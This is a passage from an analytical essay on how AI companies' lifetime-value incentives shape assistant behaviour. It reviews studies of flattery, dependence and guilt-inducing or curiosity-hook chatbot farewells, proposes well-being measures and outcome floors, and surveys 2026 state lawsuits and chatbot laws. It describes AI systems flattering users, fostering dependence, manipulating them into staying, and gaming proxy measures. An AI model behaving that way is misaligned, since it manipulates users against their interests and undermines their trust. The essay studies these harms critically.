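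There is weaker evidence that the absent person suffers as a result. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to apologize after flattery, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But in an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot, compared with a neutral one, neither made people blame the other party more nor made them less likely to consider the other side.

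The different comparisons may explain this. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so the difference they found includes any benefit of disapproval. If that benefit accounts for most of the difference, a flattering assistant leaves people about as stubborn as a neutral one would, and the absent person mainly loses the apology that a franker adviser might have prompted. Someone can also become less willing to apologize without blaming the other person more.

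The researchers asked only the users, not the people they had quarrelled with, so the harm to others is inferred from what users said they felt and intended. The claim that this harm costs the firm nothing needs less evidence here than elsewhere, since a person who isn't a customer can't leave. Some of the harm may still affect the user. Some people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written lost a relationship over it, and conversations of that kind got poor ratings.

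### Harm and continued use compared

The table lists what each study measured. To show that a harm is churn-neutral, a study would need a clear harm in the middle column and unchanged retention or spending among real customers in the last.

| Study | Evidence of harm | Evidence of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | False beliefs and regretted actions, judged from transcripts | Thumbs up or down |
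| *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* | Lower unaided scores in some trials, higher in another | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | Less willingness to repair a conflict | Stated intention to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Less satisfaction with other people | Dropout among paid participants |
| Fang and colleagues | More loneliness among heavier users, cause unknown | Minutes of use per day |
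| Kirk and colleagues | Growing attachment with no health benefit | Stated plans and voluntary goodbyes |

No row meets both conditions. For flattery and warmth, the evidence in the last column suggests that people would stay at least as long, and perhaps longer. There is no such evidence for skill loss, so the claim depends on how plausible it is that people won't notice the loss or won't blame the assistant for it. The companies could fill in the last column from their own records, because they know who renews.

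### When pressure drives people away

Some of the farewell tactics that companion apps use would probably lose a firm customers, so this argument may not apply to them. De Freitas and colleagues found that restraining and needy farewells increased people's intention to leave, made them more willing to criticize the app to others, and made them more likely to think the company could face legal trouble. All three reactions would count against these tactics in the lifetime value formula.

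The penalty might be larger than average, because the tactics reach an app's heaviest users most often. De Freitas and colleagues found an explicit goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations from three chatbots, and in more than 50 percent of the longest ones. A firm whose chatbot makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is therefore most likely to annoy its heaviest users, although they may also be the most attached to it.

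When a chatbot uses guilt to pressure users, they have none of the usual reasons for staying after a harm. They notice the pressure at once, know it came from the chatbot, dislike it and are the only people it affects. Hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say works through curiosity instead of anger, and did not make people more inclined to leave. A firm that trained its chatbot on lifetime value would therefore have a reason to stop using guilt but not to stop the hints.

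## Adding measures of how the user fares

A firm would need a user-side measure to register a harm that doesn't make people leave, such as the curiosity hook. Such a measure tracks how the user fares (her skill, health, regret or progress towards her goals) rather than what the firm earns. The firm could ask users directly, train on their answers, or keep lifetime value as the goal and limit the harm allowed in pursuing it. Courts and legislatures can also make the harm expensive for the firm.

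### Asking users what they want on reflection

The Knight-Georgetown Institute defines long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It wrote the definition for recommender systems and gives most weight to settings that users choose. Where those are missing, a platform can look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or use the survey to predict how everyone else would answer. Clicks and visits don't count as evidence unless they agree with something users have said they want.

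The institute treats regret and loss of self-control as warning signs. If a meaningful number of users report either, the design is failing them. Outsiders can survey users to check whether the platform is serving their long-term preferences. Questions about regret and self-control detect harms that people recognize but don't leave over, such as late nights with a chatbot they are otherwise glad to have.

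Meta's survey about returning is also presented as a measure of long-term user value. A compulsive viewer's likely return would count as value in that survey, but the institute would treat her loss of control as a warning.

Even a feature that protects users from overuse can have return visits as its goal. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model how often a person visits, λ, and how much interest she has left, z, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform answers a share p of her requests by suggesting a break:

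dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1−p)

dz/dt = γz(1−z) − δzλ(1−p)

Here β is the pull of the recommendations and α is the rate at which the habit fades without them. The user's interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and use depletes it at a rate set by δ. The system times its breaks to maximize long-run visits. In the steady state, it should suggest breaks only if her interest would otherwise settle below half its maximum, and then just often enough to bring it back to half. Fishery managers use much the same rule to maximize a catch. If β is four times α, the system should answer half her requests with a break, and she will then visit a third more often than if it never suggested one. But a user whose interest stays above half its maximum gets no breaks, even if she is losing sleep.

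Asking users about regret is practical for a large firm. To detect a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent in the share of users who regret the time they spent, the firm needs about 31,000 answers from each group. If one person in fifty replies, it would have to invite about 1.6 million people per group.

It is harder to make the answers count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want to see, and add a term to each item's usual score:

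score = usual score + w × fit with the request

In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, this increased people's satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. But Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set weights like w through A/B tests, and a firm that judges those tests by retention will listen to its users only to the extent that doing so improves retention. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting each user set the weight, which would avoid this problem.

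A firm can also get flattering answers by asking straight after a pleasant chat, or by surveying only people who still use the assistant. Even surveys conducted honestly miss harms that users are unaware of, such as an overlooked tax deduction or a false belief they still hold.

### Training for well-being

In *Position*, four academics call on AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for work such as coding and summarizing. In the new mode, the user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what she asks, a collaborator who thinks with her or a coach who challenges her. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and she could overrule it.

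Training would also reward less regret and sustained progress towards the user's goals. Suppose a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer each time, but hearing it for several weeks can lead the user to put off assessing the situation honestly, and ratings of individual replies would not penalize that.

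The easiest signal to collect in the proposal is a score for each reply, based on habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these habits lead to better outcomes. The hardest signal to collect comes from asking people days or weeks later how things turned out. Their answers are used to train the assistant to prefer whole conversations that were followed by less regret.

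A third option, between these in cost, trains a model to predict the eventual outcome during the conversation. Suppose it predicts a 40 percent chance of a good outcome at the start, then 60, 50 and 70 percent after the assistant's next three replies. Each reply is rewarded by the change in the prediction, so the three earn 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, in addition to any later reward for the real outcome. These extra rewards add up to the total change in the prediction, 0.3, so the assistant gains nothing by padding the conversation. This technique, called potential-based shaping, gives earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. It doesn't define a good outcome, though, and a firm that skipped the follow-ups and rewarded the prediction alone would train its assistant to raise the prediction even when the outcome doesn't improve.

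Training on users' reported regret and progress towards their goals could discourage flattery and dependence that people enjoy, because it doesn't rely on their approval in the moment. But an assistant can also reduce reported regret by talking people out of it, or speed up their progress by steering them towards easier goals.

The four researchers consider four objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
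|---|---|
| Most people like assistants trained on ordinary preferences, and one that lectured them would lose users | The mode is optional and the default stays |
| Follow-ups are noisy, patchy and a risk to privacy | Collect little, and only from volunteers. Engagement and retention targets also shape people's lives, without any audit |
| Somebody has to decide what is good for the user | She picks the role, sees the reasons and can overrule them |
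| Changes to the product around the model would be enough | A model trained for approval would keep working against them |

The reply on paternalism is reasonable, and it includes the concession that defaults and labels can still steer people. But making the coaching mode optional limits whom it can help, because people who mistake their assistant's flattery for frankness have little reason to switch it on.

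### Floors under the user's outcomes

A firm can keep lifetime value as its goal and still limit what it does to get there. If θ stands for everything that training can change about the assistant, the problem becomes

maximize CLV(θ) subject to Uₖ(θ) ≥ fₖ for every k

Each U is a separately measured outcome, such as hours of sleep or a score on a test taken without the assistant, and each f is the floor below which it may not fall. The usual way to solve this is to combine the goal and the floors in one expression:

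CLV(θ) + Σ μₖ·(Uₖ(θ) − fₖ)

The multiplier μ is never negative. During training, the firm raises μ while the outcome is below its floor and lowers it towards zero while the outcome is above. Once training settles, μ is the lifetime value per user that the firm would lose by raising the floor by one unit.

The table shows four versions of a bookkeeping assistant for people who want to learn. The scores and retention rates are invented, and the margin and discount rate are the same as for Nadia's $20 plan.

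| Version | Score without the assistant | Monthly retention | CLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains every step | 70 | 95.0% | $202 |
| Explains when asked | 68 | 95.5% | $220 |
| Rarely explains | 64 | 95.8% | $233 |
| Does everything | 58 | 96.0% | $242 |

Without a floor, the firm picks the version that does everything. With a floor of 64 points, it picks the one that rarely explains, at a cost of $9 per user. Raising the floor to 68 costs another $13 per user, or about $3.20 for each additional point, which is the kind of price μ measures. The firm could instead add a fixed bonus for skill to its objective. A bonus of $2 a point would lead it to the same version as a floor of 64, but a bonus of $1 would change nothing. The firm would need figures like these to know which bonus to use.

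Nadia loses sleep to late-night sessions but blames work. Suppose the firm could train a version that winds conversations down after midnight, and that she would renew at the same rate and cost the same to serve. Both versions are worth $202, so training on lifetime value alone might produce either. A floor on sleep rules out the harmful one, and the floor's multiplier is zero because the firm gives up no lifetime value. Strictly churn-neutral harms are therefore the cheapest to prevent, since the firm pays only for measurement and engineering. Floors cost more where the harm raises retention, as in the bookkeeping table.

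An average can stay above its floor even when the results are disastrous for one user in a thousand, so for severe harms the firm would have to limit the share of people who suffer them. It would also need a quick proxy for each outcome during training, and the assistant could learn to raise the proxy without improving the outcome, for example by drilling people on the test that serves as the proxy. Outcomes without a floor would remain unprotected.

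### Holdouts that record more than renewals

Only a long comparison can show whether a floor is working. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms keep a holdout group for 12 months or more, publish aggregated results and submit to independent audits. An AI company could do the same and record skill, sleep and loneliness in both groups alongside renewals. If people with the new assistant were lonelier after a year but had renewed and spent as much as the others, the company would have found a churn-neutral harm. It would have to keep surveying people who cancelled, because otherwise a version that drove away its loneliest users would appear to have reduced loneliness.

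Critics are right that answers to such surveys are noisy, but so is retention. A firm needs 740,000 people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in monthly retention. With a survey, it needs only about 400 per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like that of flattery on people's satisfaction with their social interactions, and about 6,300 to detect one a quarter as large. Larger differences in retention are easy to detect after a year. If monthly retention is 95 percent, 54 percent of subscribers remain after a year, compared with 48 percent if it is 94, and a firm would need about 940 people per group to detect that difference.

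The main drawbacks are that the measurement takes time and that some people stop answering. Companies replace their models every few months, so results after a year may describe a product that no longer exists. A company that saw the harm emerging would also have to stop the experiment early.

Tests before release are faster. Testers can write conversations in which the user already has her answer and says goodbye, and count how often the assistant hints at something more to keep her talking. They can also check whether it presents guesses as fact, or recommends its maker's paid plan when a rival offers the same feature free. *Position* recommends rerunning well-being evaluations after every major update, and these tests could follow the same schedule. If the rates rose from one release to the next, the firm would have reason to suspect that its launch tests were selecting for such habits.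 The tests are cheap and need no personal data. But they detect only the habits testers thought to look for, and an assistant trained on the test conversations may behave well only in those.

### Lawsuits

Liability enters the lifetime value formula through L, the expected legal cost. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive trade practices under state law and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature draws users "further and further into engagement". It also lists the loss of critical thinking skills as a harm and blames it on a "loop of reliance". The state argues that OpenAI made the chatbot act like a friend or romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to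 state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, Florida asked for an order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that win users' trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Arizona's attorney general accused the company in a press release of engineering ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors", as quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI pointed to its parental controls,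 break reminders and protections for younger users.

Oregon followed with its own suit on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026). Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* reports that the state is seeking at least $2 billion and claims the push for more users led OpenAI to make ChatGPT overly affirming. All of these claims remain allegations, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described those in the October suits that way on 4 December.

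If about 5 percent of ChatGPT's billion weekly users pay, $2 billion is about $40 per paying user. That is large enough to matter, since it happens to equal the gain from dependence in the example where retention rose to 96 percent. But a firm discounts a claim by its chance of losing, and if that chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $4 per paying user. The eight states also want OpenAI to hand over profits from young users who were harmed. If courts reliably ordered that, the firm would no longer gain from keeping those users dependent.

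Liability works best when somebody can identify a victim and a cause. Like churn, it is a weak check on harms people haven't noticed, because they don't sue or leave over them. State investigators can look for those harms in a firm's records, and a group led by New York and California has begun to do so. New York's subpoena to OpenAI covers documents on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

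People harmed by someone else's use of an assistant can sue even though they have no subscription to cancel, but it is unclear whether they can win. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognize such claims.

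### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislatures can ban a technique without waiting for a victim to prove harm. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. The strictest limits on engagement apply to minors, and those in Washington, Oregon and New York take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, praising them excessively to prolong use, discouraging breaks, and simulating loneliness or guilt when they want to leave. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon mainly targets rewards that reinforce or prolong use.

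New York's law, which the governor signed on 28 October, bans flattery and sycophancy towards minors, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). It also forbids driving engagement in ways that override the system's safety guardrails, but it doesn't seem to restrict other ways of driving engagement.

California has gone furthest in limiting use itself. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that a law signed in September requires companion chatbots for children, by default, to switch off notifications and stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits are easy to check, but they apply equally to useful and wasted time.

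Washington's list includes making users feel guilty for leaving, which training on lifetime value might already discourage. It doesn't include hinting that the assistant has one more thing to say, but the list gives only examples, so a court might still decide that it covers such hints.

Oregon lets individuals claim $1,000 per violation, so one user in 25 would have to win a claim to cancel a gain of $40 per user from dependence. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. At that maximum, one penalty for every 625 users would cancel the gain.

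These laws may be hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise". The forum's policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where New York would draw the line between "ordinary conversational responsiveness" and prohibited behaviour (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features. A technology industry group objected that New York's law could cut children off from tools that help them learn (Geo News, *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, 2026).

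Some of the rules also conflict with the proposal to train for well-being. An assistant has to remember what a teenager said in earlier sessions to notice that she has sought the same reassurance every night for a month. New York's law forbids it to use personal matters that a minor shared in an earlier session, and California's requires lasting memory to be off by default for children. Both rules protect privacy and make it harder for a firm to exploit attachment, but they also stop the assistant from recognizing a pattern over weeks.

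### Why a firm might refuse

Privacy is a problem for adults too, since a firm that measures their sleep and loneliness acquires intimate records it could use to sell them things. An outside research group could hold the answers and give the firm only averages, but the answers would then be harder to use in training.

Paternalism is harder to avoid. Asking users what they want respects their judgment but misses anything they are wrong about. Tests of skill or accuracy can catch those mistakes, but someone other than the user has to decide that the results matter. If the firm required the assistant to keep users' bookkeeping skills above a minimum level, the assistant would only become more tedious for people who never wanted to learn bookkeeping, so the firm could apply the requirement only to users who say they want to learn. That won't work for false beliefs, because hardly anyone asks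 for help abandoning a theory they think is true.

The most practical objection to these measures is that they can cost the firm money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) makes a similar point about feeds, where designing for engagement suits platforms that depend on advertising. If 50 million subscribers behaved like those in the bookkeeping table, a floor of 68 points would cost the firm about $1.1 billion in lifetime value. A rival without the floor could also attract customers who prefer to have everything done for them. A law that applied to every company would remove that part of the cost, because those customers could not get a version that teaches them less from another company.

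A firm may prefer not to measure harm to users even where preventing it would cost almost nothing, as with Nadia's sleep. Records showing that a new version made people lonelier would help the firm fix it, but they would also help anyone who sued. A legislature could require every company to measure these harms, or limit the penalties for firms that publish their results and act on them.
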